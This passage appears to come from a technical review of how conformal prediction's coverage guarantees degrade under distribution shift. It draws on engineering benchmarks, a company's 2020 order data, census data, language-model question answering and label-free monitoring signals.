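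Shukla and colleagues also calibrated on labels from the held-out cohort as a diagnostic check. This does not test transfer, and neither does the pancreatic study's calibration on 37 TCGA tumors. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) does not test it either, because the 90.2% coverage it reports on external images came after recalibrating with 1,000 labels from those images.

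## Tabular and engineering data: simulated shifts compared with real ones

Researchers often test conformal prediction on tabular data, such as sensor readings or sales records, by resampling one dataset to create a shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) did this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* with 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They randomly split the data in half and drew shifted test cases from one half, favoring measurements with low sound frequencies and a thick layer of slowed air along the airfoil's surface. This is a pure covariate shift because every shifted case is still one of the original measurements.

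Even a simulated shift of this kind can raise or lower coverage. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) used records of 1,994 US communities to simulate four shifts, each based on the population share of one racial group. With an unadjusted threshold, coverage was far below nominal in the shift based on the Black population and slightly above nominal in the one based on the White population.

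### Three grades of shift

The engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues compares resampling with harsher changes on the same datasets. It builds three grades of shift for each dataset from a shift variable, such as temperature or the age of the concrete.

1. A random split of the source data, with no shift.
2. Selective resampling, in which cases with high values of the shift variable are more likely to go to the target. For example, an hour at a power plant that is one standard deviation hotter than average has an 18% chance of going to the source, and an hour that is one standard deviation cooler has an 82% chance.
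3. A hard shift, in which the target lies wholly beyond a cutoff or in a new operating regime.

The table shows the hard shifts. The last column gives the prediction error on the target as a multiple of the error on held-out source cases, using the median of 11 methods.

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Source | Target | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6× |
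| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing ratio up to 25% | Glazing ratio of 40% | 5.6× |
| CCPP | Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4× |
| Yacht | Resistance of a hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70× |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14× |
| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of a turbofan engine | One fault mode | A second fault mode added | 1.4× |
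| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide in a street | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2× |

Only Air Quality follows a real deployment over time. Energy, Naval and C-MAPSS come from simulators, and Yacht comes from towing-tank tests. The hard shifts are therefore realistic scenarios, but most were not recorded as conditions changed for a deployed model.

The next table gives the mean coverage, in percent, of seven of the benchmark's 12 methods at a nominal coverage of 95%. The Gaussian process's forecast has a standard deviation that grows with distance from the training data. The deep ensemble combines five neural networks and widens its intervals when the networks disagree. NGBoost fits decision trees to predict the mean and the spread.

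| Method | Random split | Selective resampling | Worst group, resampling | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width conformal, with trees | 96 | 89 | 79 | 48 | 0.22 |
| CQR, with trees | 96 | 91 | 83 | 56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 90 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 79 | 70 | 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile random forest | 93 | 92 | 87 | 55 | 0.26 |
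| NGBoost | 88 | 81 | 72 | 40 | 0.15 |

The table gives width as a share of the full range of true values in the dataset. It omits a weighted version of CQR, which often abstains and is covered in a later section.

Selective resampling lowered coverage by an average of 7 points for the fixed-width conformal method and 5 points for CQR. Coverage was lower in the worst group of cases, such as the oldest concrete or the fastest ships. Part of that shortfall is due to chance, because groups with as few as 15 test cases were included. But on three datasets the groups are ranges of the shift variable, so a shortfall is expected in groups far from the source data.

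The hard shifts lowered coverage much more, and the size of the drop depended on the type of change. Across the 11 methods that always return a finite interval, coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets with a cutoff on an input and 81% on C-MAPSS and Air Quality, where the source and target inputs overlap but the relation between inputs and answer differs. Coverage for a single method also varied widely between datasets. The conformal Gaussian process covered 100% of the Concrete cases and 99% of the C-MAPSS cases, but only 32% of the Yacht cases.

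Coverage tended to fall more where forecast error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 77 combinations of method and dataset. This suggests a check for a deployed model that needs only a few labeled target cases. If errors on those cases are several times larger than on the source, the intervals are probably too narrow.

### Why intervals from trees stop moving

A decision tree divides the inputs at cutoffs learned from the training data. If the highest cutoff for a building's glazing ratio is 20%, two otherwise identical buildings with ratios of 25% and 40% are on the same side of every glazing cutoff and get the same forecast. A model that adds or averages hundreds of trees has the same limitation. If it also predicts the ends of an interval, those stay the same above the highest cutoff too.

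In the Energy data, heating load rises with glazing, but the average forecast from the quantile forest and CQR stayed at 22.8 kWh/m² when glazing rose from 25% to 40%. The observed average at 40% was 25.4 kWh/m². The intervals were narrow because the models had been accurate on the source data, so an error of this size left most true values outside them. Coverage was between 2% and 4% for all five tree-based methods. In the Yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, coverage was zero.

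Conformal calibration could not prevent this, because it adjusted the intervals using errors from glazing ratios at which the trees worked well. The two lowest conformal results in the table above are therefore partly due to the trees' poor extrapolation. A conformal method built on a model that extrapolates better might lose less coverage, though the benchmark found no model that was reliable on every dataset.

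The other models fail differently. Far from the training data, a Gaussian process's predictions return toward its overall average, and its intervals widen at a rate that depends on its kernel, the function that determines how similar its predictions are for nearby cases. With the default kernel, its intervals covered every Naval target case but were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of true values. The deep ensemble followed the rising trend in the Energy data, with an average forecast of 24.5 kWh/m². Its intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, but not wide enough. Multiplying their widths by a factor fitted on target errors could improve coverage and still leave the intervals wider where errors are larger. Fixed-width intervals scaled this way would all still have the same width.

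### Why tuning on source data stops helping

Lawal and colleagues also tested whether choosing better model settings protects coverage. In each run, they held out part of the source training data, tried several settings for each of eight methods, and kept each method's setting with the best Winkler score, which combines interval width with a penalty for misses. They then compared the improvement on the held-out source data with the improvement on each kind of test set. Eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds gave 280 comparisons for each kind of test set.

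| Test set | Rank correlation with the source improvement | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 59% |
| Selective resampling | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Tuning helps under selective resampling because the source still contains some cases like those in the target. When the target lies outside the source range, there are no such cases on which to compare settings. For example, a straight line and a gentle curve might predict a courier's delivery times equally well for trips of up to 10 km. Their forecasts for a 20 km trip can still differ greatly, and we can't tell which is right from data on the shorter trips.

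Although the average benefit was roughly zero, coverage on individual datasets changed by up to 47 points. Switching from the default kernel to the one that source validation preferred raised the conformal Gaussian process's coverage on Energy from 25% to 72%, but lowered it on Naval from 100% to 54%. Part of the coverage lost on Naval had come from uselessly wide intervals, but the Winkler score still became more than five times worse.

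### A sensor in its first winter

The Air Quality data come from a low-cost sensor that stood beside a certified instrument on an Italian street. The models were trained to convert the sensor's signals into carbon monoxide levels using data from March to November 2004, and were tested on data from December 2004 to April 2005. For each input, at most 1.6% of the test readings fell outside the training range. But winter weather and the sensor's aging changed the carbon monoxide level that a given signal corresponded to.

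Coverage across the 11 methods was 71–92%. For one seed, Lawal and colleagues also measured coverage by month. From December to March, it was 86–93% for CQR, 77–84% for the deep ensemble, and 69–74% for the Gaussian process. On held-out hours from the earlier period, coverage had been 93–97%. It fell in the first winter month and then stayed at about the same level, so tests on the preceding months did not indicate the drop.

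This was the mildest hard shift in the benchmark. The Gaussian processes had the highest average coverage across hard shifts but the lowest on this one. Their intervals widen when inputs differ from the training data, and these inputs were mostly similar to it.

### One company's orders in 2020

A much larger loss occurred in a company's sales records. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models to fill in eight fields of an order, such as its payment terms or the plant that would supply it. All eight tasks used the same calendar split:

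- training data from before February 2020,
- validation data from February to July 2020, with the first half of the records used for calibration and the rest for checking coverage,
- test data from after July 2020.

Lee used LightGBM classifiers, which sum the outputs of many decision trees, and repeated each task with 50 random seeds. The prediction sets used APS without randomization at a nominal coverage of 90%. For a placebo split from before the pandemic, Lee trained the models on data from 2018, validated them on the first half of 2019 and tested them on the second half. The table gives mean coverage in percent and drops in percentage points from the validation period to the test period. Incoterms are standard terms that divide shipping costs and risks between buyer and seller.

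| Predicted field | Classes | Validation coverage | Test coverage | Drop | Placebo drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6 | 12.4 | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Incoterms, per item | 13 | 95.0 | 83.7 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
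| Incoterms, per order | 13 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sampling noise cannot explain these drops, since each task had more than 35,000 calibration cases. The placebo drops were at least six times smaller, and 143 times smaller for shipping condition, except for the sales office, where neither split caused a noticeable loss. The passage of half a year is therefore not enough to explain the losses in 2020. But the placebo models also had a shorter training period, so the pandemic is not the only difference between the two splits.

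The timing makes it harder to attribute the loss of coverage to the arrival of COVID-19. The pandemic had already begun when the calibration data were collected, and coverage in the second half of the validation data was still near or above 90% on seven tasks. The guarantee failed because of a further change between those months and the period after July. A change in the company's products or record-keeping at that time could have produced the same results.

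Coverage also varied widely between seeds, which is hard to see from the averages. For the sales group, mean test coverage was 12.4% but the median was 0.5%, so most models failed almost completely and a few did much better. For the shipping point, the mean was 72.7% and the median 89.9%. A company that deployed one of these models could have had coverage anywhere in this wide range, and could not have predicted it from the validation coverage.

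### Identifiers used as inputs

Lee traces the worst failures to models that depended on transaction identifiers. For shipping condition and sales group, the most important input was the sales document number, and only 2% of its values occurred in both the training and test data. The overlap was 61% for the sales organization, the main stable input of the sales office task, and 58% for the products and customers that mattered most for the item-level Incoterms. A later section examines whether a model's dependence on one input can predict such failures.

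An obvious objection is that the shift merely exposed a modeling error. A document number identifies one transaction and has no lasting connection with how the goods should be shipped, so a careful analyst would have removed it.

The results give the reply some support. With the same data and split, the drop for shipping condition was 72 points with LightGBM, 47 with XGBoost, 16 with a random forest and 1 with CatBoost, so the calendar change alone did not determine the loss. But no model was safe on every task, since CatBoost lost 62 points on the shipping point, where LightGBM lost 18. XGBoost, the random forest and CatBoost each ran with a single seed, so their figures are less certain given how much LightGBM's results varied.

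Two observations limit how much of the loss the identifiers can explain. New document numbers also appear in an ordinary half-year, yet the placebo drops were at most 2 points, and tasks that relied mainly on products and customers still lost about 10 points. Users need to find this kind of modeling error before deployment, but the usual check on held-out validation data did not reveal it. Refitting the models without the document number would show how much of the loss it caused.

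Lee's evidence about the identifiers is also inconsistent. A supplementary list of inputs for the order-level tasks omits the document number and shows no overlap in sales organization between training and test data, which contradicts the overlap of 61%. These inconsistencies affect the explanation for the coverage drops but not the drops themselves.

The APS score may also have contributed. Lee concludes that the models became confidently wrong, but on the three worst tasks their accuracy rose by 1 to 12 points as their confidence increased. Without randomization, a class with a probability of 0.98 has an APS score of 0.98 even when it is the model's top choice. If the threshold is 0.90, that class is excluded and the set is empty, even if the model is right. Growing confidence could therefore lower coverage without any new errors. This can't happen if the code always keeps the top class,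 so confirming this explanation would require checking the prediction sets.

The results with RAPS are consistent with this explanation. Its rank penalty can push the threshold above 1, in which case a confident top choice is never excluded. Over ten seeds, RAPS reduced the coverage drop for the sales group from 74 points to 10, though its sets averaged 232 of the 459 classes. It did not help with the shipping condition, which has far fewer classes.

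### Moving between places and populations

The choice of split can matter as much as the dataset. Lee split Covertype, which records terrain and forest type in four US wilderness areas, in two ways. Coverage fell by 82 points when the model was trained on two areas, calibrated on a third and tested on the fourth. It fell by only 8 points when the source was one area and the target was the other three. On Adult, a census dataset, coverage fell by 1.4 points when a model trained to predict the income of people under 50 was tested on people aged 50 and over.

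On US census data, coverage after a shift has been both too high and too low. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) used conformalized quantile regression (CQR) to predict people's incomes. Intervals calibrated on Californians for 90% coverage covered clearly more than 90% of Pennsylvanians, probably because incomes in Pennsylvania were easier to predict.

Coverage moved the other way in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), which used the simpler task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The prediction sets missed their 80% coverage target when they were calibrated on data from New York and tested on data from South Dakota. Reweighting the New York cases to match South Dakota's mix of inputs brought coverage closer to the target but did not restore it. The paper's explanation is that the two states differ in how personal characteristics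 relate to income, as well as in the characteristics themselves. Errors in the estimated weights may also have contributed, since the model had 76 input variables.

The same paper found a similar failure between two runs of a psychology experiment. Participants rated how willing they were to share news headlines, and some first received a prompt to think about accuracy. The data came from 811 participants in the original study and 1,583 in a replication. Prediction intervals based on the original study fell short of 80% coverage on the replication, because the two groups' answers were not exchangeable even though the procedure was the same. Weighting again helped only slightly.

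Fraud data are a further problem because criminals can change their methods in response to detection, and because fraudulent cases are usually a small minority, so average coverage can hide poor coverage of them. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a classification test in which a tenth of the samples were shifted. Ordinary conformal sets covered 90% of all cases but only about 47% of the hard ones. Few published studies measure coverage loss on actual credit or fraud records, so the size of the problem there is unclear.

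### What resampling leaves out

A courier firm that oversamples rush-hour trips from last year's records can test how its prediction intervals perform on a busier mix of trips, but not how they perform after a bridge closes or in a district it has never served.

Selective resampling thus preserves two conditions that real change can break: the relation between input and answer stays fixed, and every kind of target case also occurs in the source. The winter sensor readings broke the first condition but mostly kept the second. The datasets with a cutoff on an input broke the second, even where the physical law stayed the same, and lost far more coverage. Whether a shift is natural or made by an experimenter is therefore a poor guide to its severity. A better guide is whether the source contains similar cases and whether they would still have the same answers.

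Passing a resampling test is good evidence that a predictor can handle a different mix of familiar cases. Lawal and colleagues recommend going further by splitting past data along the variable that will change in use, such as time, site or operating range. Such a split includes real changes, but only those that have already happened. Testing the order models on the second half of 2019 would have shown coverage falling by at most 2 points, but in the second half of 2020 it fell by more than 70 points on three of the eight tasks.

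## Coverage of language models on new topics and tasks

A language model can answer in free text, which has no fixed list of classes or numerical scale. Measuring its coverage therefore requires defining the prediction set and setting a rule for when the set counts as correct.

### What a prediction set is for text

Researchers use three main kinds of prediction set.

| Prediction set | Covered when | Always covered but useless |
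|---|---|---|
| Some of the options of a multiple-choice question | The correct option is among them | All the options |
| Some of the answers the model gives when asked repeatedly | At least one of them is correct | Every possible answer |
| A single answer, trimmed to its most reliable claims or steps | Nothing false remains | An empty answer |

For multiple-choice questions, the model gives each option a probability, and scores such as THR work as they do for images.

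For open questions, the model answers several times. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) groups answers with the same meaning and counts a question as covered if at least one group in the set matches the correct answer. A group's share of the samples can serve as its probability. Suppose ten attempts at a word problem give 72 six times, 68 three times and 70 once. If an answer's score is the share of samples that gave more frequent answers, the scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.9, and a threshold of 0.7 gives a set of 72 and 68. If the correct answer is 75, the set misses it because the model never produced it. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the share of questions with at least one correct sample, unless the threshold is high enough to admit every possible answer.

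Trimming removes unreliable claims from a single answer. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each answer into separate claims, score each claim's reliability, and delete those at or below a threshold. Suppose a short biography contains true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a false one with 0.6. The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is 0.6, which also removes the true claim with 0.5. Calibration finds this lowest threshold for every labeled answer and takes the usual quantile of those thresholds. An answer with no claims left counts as covered, so Chen and colleagues also report how many answers keep at least one claim.

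In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's step-by-step reasoning just before the first step whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The result is covered if the kept steps contain no error.

### Text shifts that cost little coverage

Lee, whose supply-chain tasks appear in the previous section, also tested two text datasets from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with documented shifts. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, with a shift in the demographic groups involved. The task in Amazon Reviews is to predict a product's rating, with a shift in the users and the period. Lee used simple word counts as inputs. Coverage rose by 0.7 points on CivilComments and fell by 0.4 on Amazon Reviews, so a documented shift does not always reduce coverage.

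The CivilComments result is the weaker evidence because the task has only two labels. Lee excludes tasks with so few classes from the main analysis because their prediction sets have few ways to miss the correct label. For example, a set with both CivilComments labels always contains the correct one.

A shift can also make intervals too wide. *Green SARC* (2026) predicts the cost of calls to a language model, not the correctness of its answers. Its intervals were calibrated for 90% coverage on short conversations, but on long ones they contained the true cost 98.8% of the time.

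### Multiple-choice questions from another subject

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested how coverage changes when the calibration and test subjects differ. They used LLaMA-13B and 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. With THR at a nominal coverage of 90%, prediction sets calibrated on high school computer science contained the correct answer for only about 83% of business ethics questions. Coverage was closer to 90% between related subjects of similar difficulty, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

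The 83% figure is weak evidence by itself. Some subjects had only about 100 questions. If the calibration and test subjects each had 100, coverage would have a standard deviation of about 4 points even without any shift. Kumar and colleagues also chose this pair as an example from 240 possible pairs. The prediction sets were also large, averaging 3.4 of the four options when calibrated on business ethics itself. Three options picked at random would cover 75% of questions.

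Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 16 open models, 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on each subject and tested on each of the others, which gave 272 subject pairs per model. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the nominal 90%, and several models also had median coverage below 90%.

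The median is not very informative, because the design includes every pair of subjects in both directions. If biology questions get lower THR scores than law questions, the biology threshold is lower, so it covers less than 90% of the law questions, while the law threshold covers more than 90% of the biology questions. Apart from sampling noise, about half of the 272 pairs must therefore fall below 90%, however much the subjects differ. The large gaps in individual pairs are better evidence of a harmful shift.

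Lin and colleagues' method gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the target's questions. It raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets somewhat larger. Because coverage rose most where it had been lowest, they argue that the method corrects for the shift instead of simply enlarging every set. But enlarging every set could produce the same pattern, since coverage already close to 100% can hardly rise. A comparison with ordinary sets of the same average size would be more convincing. Lin and colleagues also warn that larger sets do not make the underlying model more reliable.

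*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) cites a study of ten open models in which the quality of uncertainty estimates varied with clinical specialty and question type. A new mix of specialties could therefore change coverage even if every question still came from a medical exam.

### Sampled answers to harder problems

Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (*C-GRPO*, 2026) measured coverage on progressively harder problems. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and calibrated it on the same set for a nominal coverage of 88%. They then tested it on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

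| Test set | Coverage | Coverage gap, in points | Theoretical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 0.1 | 87.5% |
| MATH-Algebra | 83.6% | 4.4 | 81.5% |
| MATH-500 | 76.8% | 11.2 | 72.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.4% | 17.6 | 58.5% |

Fayyazi and colleagues compare these results with both the target and the lower bound, and call the thresholds robust because coverage stayed above the bound, which is a lenient standard. The bound is the nominal coverage minus the estimated total variation distance between source and target and a small correction for the calibration sample. For GPQA-Diamond, that is 88 − 29 − 0.5, or 58.5%. Coverage was 12 points above the bound, but the miss rate was still more than double the nominal 12%.

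The bound is also uncertain because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distance from a few features, such as the share of problems solved and the overlap in vocabulary. Two datasets can be similar on these features and differ in other ways, so the true distance may be larger and the true bound lower.

With 200 calibration cases and 200 to 400 test cases, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The gap on MATH-Algebra could therefore be due to chance, but the gap on MATH-500 is too large for that.

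The 70% coverage on GPQA-Diamond is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. When Fayyazi and colleagues calibrated on GPQA-Diamond itself, their method set the nominal coverage at only 44%. The method bases this rate on the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in 32 attempts, so that share must have been roughly half. Coverage could not then reach 70% unless the sets included answers that the model never gave.

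### Trimmed answers from another model or task

Chen and colleagues tested whether a threshold calibrated on one model's claims works for another's. They had Qwen3-4B write and score short biographies and answers to mathematics problems and everyday search questions. They calibrated one threshold on 50 of Qwen3-4B's own answers and another on a sample of 50 claims by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 threshold, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large for mathematics.

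Some scorers that check whether a reference text supports each claim kept their coverage, but they deleted many more true claims. They also behaved differently when Chen and colleagues switched to two other models, so users cannot rely on these scorers to maintain coverage.

The labelers changed along with the source of the claims. People labeled the GPT-4 claims, while another model, GPT-5-nano, labeled the rest, so different grading may explain part of the loss of coverage. The calibration samples were also small, and with only 50 cases, coverage can easily be several points off target even without any shift.

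In a simulated shift, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. Coverage fell sharply as this share rose. When 25% of the true claims were replaced, adding false claims to the calibration data at the same or a higher rate restored coverage but left many more answers empty. Adding them at a rate of only 10% left coverage far below the target. All these tests supplied the correct reference document, so they do not measure what happens when a search retrieves the wrong one.

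Cheung and colleagues tested how coverage changes when calibration and test data come from different kinds of mathematics. They calibrated on Arithmetic, a set of solutions to nested expressions such as (9 + 7) × 5, and allowed errors in 5% of the trimmed solutions. On GSM8K, 14.8% of the trimmed solutions contained an error, so coverage was about 85% instead of 95%. When they calibrated and tested on the same dataset, the error rate was close to 5% for both datasets.

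The transfer may have failed because the two datasets need very different thresholds. In the paper's worked examples, the highest acceptable risk score is 0.995 for Arithmetic and 0.156 for GSM8K. The threshold can be this lax for Arithmetic because only about 8% of its solutions contain any error, so removing a few of the riskiest steps is enough. The same threshold would let through many of the faulty steps in GSM8K.

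### Deciding which outputs a person should check

A conformal threshold can also select outputs for human review. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses a verifier model to score how well a cited passage supports a claim and sends low-scoring citations to human reviewers. Calibration sets the cutoff so that reviewers see a chosen share of the bad citations, such as 90%.

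This guarantee failed when bad citations became harder to recognize. In SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with human labels, the cited passage is often on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. The verifier gave these citations an average score of 0.50, much higher than it gave the bad citations used for calibration, so more of them passed without review. Recalibrating on bad citations from the new data restored the guarantee, but reviewers had to check more citations, including more good ones.

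*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into formal logic and sets aside unusual ones before the model processes them. Its filter compares each instruction with a calibration sample and limits how often it rejects an ordinary one. According to the paper, no such filter can detect every shifted input, and the guarantee for the remaining instructions still requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration data. A citation that fails to support its claim might pass a similar filter if its topic is ordinary.

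### Shifts that leave the questions unchanged

A language model's scores can change even when the questions stay the same. Cheung and colleagues list possible causes, including changes to the prompts, the text-generating model, the verifier and the rules for labeling errors.

Kumar and colleagues used ten prompts per subject that differed only in the example question, and accuracy varied between them. They averaged the option probabilities over all ten. A user who calibrated on these averages but deployed a single prompt to save money would apply the threshold to a different distribution of scores.

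Decoding settings have a similar effect on sampled answers. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. In the word problem above, a lower temperature might produce 72 nine times out of ten and 68 once. The score for 68 would then rise from 0.6 to 0.9, above the threshold of 0.7, and the set would leave out 68 even if it were the correct answer. The number of samples matters too, and Fayyazi and colleagues fit a separate threshold for each number they use, from 2 to 32.

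After a change of prompt, settings or model version, the user can rerun the old calibration questions and compute a new threshold. Multiple-choice questions need no new labels because the answer key still applies. Trimmed answers take more work to recalibrate because the new model writes new claims, which someone has to check.

The grader's accuracy can also change with the topic. Suppose a model used as a grader finds no false claims in 90% of trimmed answers, but a careful person would find a false claim in 10% of those. Actual coverage is then at most 81%. If the grader misses more errors on unfamiliar topics, measured coverage can stay at 90% while actual coverage falls. If it is stricter on those topics, measured coverage can fall even though the answers are just as accurate. Chen and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-5-nano, by comparing its labels with human ones. A shift study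 should make this comparison on both source and target answers, because the grader may be accurate on only one of them.

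## Noticing lost coverage without target labels

Measuring coverage requires true labels, which can arrive late or never. A courier firm learns within the hour whether a delivery time fell inside its predicted interval, but a hospital may wait months to confirm a diagnosis. Without labels, the user can only monitor other quantities. The table compares five of them by how closely they tracked coverage on the target data.

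| Signal | Data needed | Rank correlation with coverage or its loss | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detectors | Target inputs | At most 0.19 | 8 supply-chain tasks |
| Class accuracy, confidence and coverage on the source | Source only | 0.06 to 0.19 | About 1,000 classes of drawings |
| Share of importance held by the top feature | Source only | 0.85 | 16 classification tasks |
| Change in the model's confidence, up or down | Target inputs | 0.93 | 7 supply-chain tasks |
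| Growth of forecast error | Target labels | 0.74 | 77 pairs of method and engineering dataset |

The tests differ too much for small differences between the correlations to matter. Signals computed only from source data can show that a model is fragile, but not that a shift has occurred.

### Set size

Growing prediction sets may be a sign of lost coverage, since a less certain model should return larger sets. Kasa and Taylor list growth under shift among their main findings, though their results include exceptions. The table shows how average set size changed from ordinary ImageNet photographs to the renditions in ImageNet-R, along with coverage on the renditions.

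| Network | THR set size | THR coverage | APS set size | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.05 → 3.37 | 50% | 9.1 → 26.6 | 71% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.79 → 2.74 | 53% | 6.4 → 22.7 | 72% |
| DeiT-S | 1.42 → 1.39 | 51% | 90.5 → 73.5 | 85% |
| DeiT-B | 1.24 → 1.01 | 55% | 11.6 → 43.1 | 81% |
| ViT-S | 1.37 → 1.32 | 52% | 4.5 → 26.3 | 78% |
| ViT-B | 1.19 → 0.95 | 58% | 4.6 → 27.5 | 84% |

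All four transformers returned smaller THR sets even as their coverage fell from 90% to below 60%. THR sets can shrink when a network is uncertain because fewer classes score above the cutoff. Similarly, Kasa and colleagues found that without their correction, set sizes hardly varied with coverage across 19 types of image corruption.

The size of APS sets gives a better warning of lost coverage, though DeiT-S's APS sets shrank too. Growth in APS sets also doesn't show whether coverage fell. On low-contrast images, for example, DeiT-B's sets grew so much that coverage rose above 90%.

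Set size is more useful for finding which target examples have less reliable prediction sets. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, Sharma and Dutta found that APS sets with more than 100 classes contained the true class only 59% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Sets with a single class contained it at least 89% of the time.

For numerical forecasts, fixed-width intervals give no signal of lost coverage. Lawal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between interval width and forecast error within each target dataset under the engineering benchmark's hard shifts. The median was about 0.22 for tree-based quantile methods and 0.65 for the deep ensemble, whose intervals still covered only 60% of cases.

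### Empty and full sets

An empty prediction set always misses the true answer, and a set with every label always contains it. Counting both kinds of set therefore gives an upper and a lower bound on coverage without any target labels. When Eniolade moved the XGBoost kidney model to MIMIC-IV, the share of empty sets rose from 3% to 53%. Coverage could then be at most 47%, which is enough to reject the 90% target, and it was actually 23%.

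The same count gives no information about the logistic regression model's coverage. That model gave every patient a single answer, so its coverage could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%. Its share of single answers had risen from 93% on the source to 100%, so it looked more decisive as its coverage collapsed. Eniolade's deployment checklist counts single answers in a model's favor, and four of the five models met that criterion on MIMIC-IV.

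*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a finer limit on the coverage gap from the scores of all candidate labels, which must include the true label's score. According to the paper, this limit can be loose when nothing is known about the shift.

### Changes in confidence

A model can become more confident on unfamiliar data, contrary to what users often expect. In the supply-chain tasks, Lee measured confidence by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. Entropy fell by 0.75 to 1.98 in the three tasks with the largest coverage losses and rose by 0.03 to 0.47 in four others. An alarm that reacts only to rising entropy would therefore have missed the three largest losses.

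Lee calls these models confidently wrong and reports that their prediction sets shrank, but gives no set sizes. A count of empty sets would help show whether APS had instead excluded correct top choices.

An alarm for entropy changes in either direction would have worked much better. The absolute change in entropy ranks the seven tasks almost in order of lost coverage, with a correlation of 0.93. This pattern is visible only in hindsight, in one company's data from one period, so it needs testing elsewhere. But entropy is easy to monitor because it requires only the model's outputs.

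### Shift detectors

Lee also applied three standard detectors to the eight tasks:

- The kernel test (maximum mean discrepancy) compares how similar cases are within each sample and between the two samples.
- The classifier test trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases.
- The population stability index compares the share of cases in each range of values.

All three measures detected a shift in every task, but their values had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the coverage loss. The stability index's detections are weak evidence of a shift, because Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a detection, far below the usual cutoff of 0.1.

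A better detector of input changes would not have solved the problem. Lee's supplement lists the same six inputs for all five order-level tasks, so a detector that uses only these inputs must give the same result for each task. But the sales office task lost almost no coverage and the payment terms task lost 77 points, because their models use the inputs differently.

Detectors can also miss a harmful shift. Lawal and colleagues point out that no check on inputs can detect a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In their air-quality data, nearly all winter readings fell within the training range of each input, so a simple range check would have given little warning.

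One input check that did identify extrapolation was counting how often a weighted conformal predictor (explained in the next section) abstained. On the five engineering datasets split at a cutoff on an input, it abstained on at least 95% of target cases, compared with at most 31% after a random split. The 31% came from a dataset with few calibration cases, so a high abstention rate can also mean that the calibration sample is too small.

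A detector's alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but it does not show that coverage has fallen.

### Figures from the source data

Source data are available before deployment, so it would be useful to predict from them where coverage will fail. The class-level statistics that Sharma and Dutta tested barely predicted this, as reported earlier. Lee instead measured how much source validation coverage varied between models trained with different random seeds. This variation had a correlation of 0.45 with the coverage loss, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

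Feature concentration did better. It measures how much a model depends on its most important input, using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one contributed. If φ₁ is the top input's average absolute contribution and the sum covers all inputs, then

C = φ₁ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ).

Average contributions of 5, 3 and 2 give a concentration of 50%. The reasoning is that a model that relies mainly on one input has little else to base its predictions on if that input changes.

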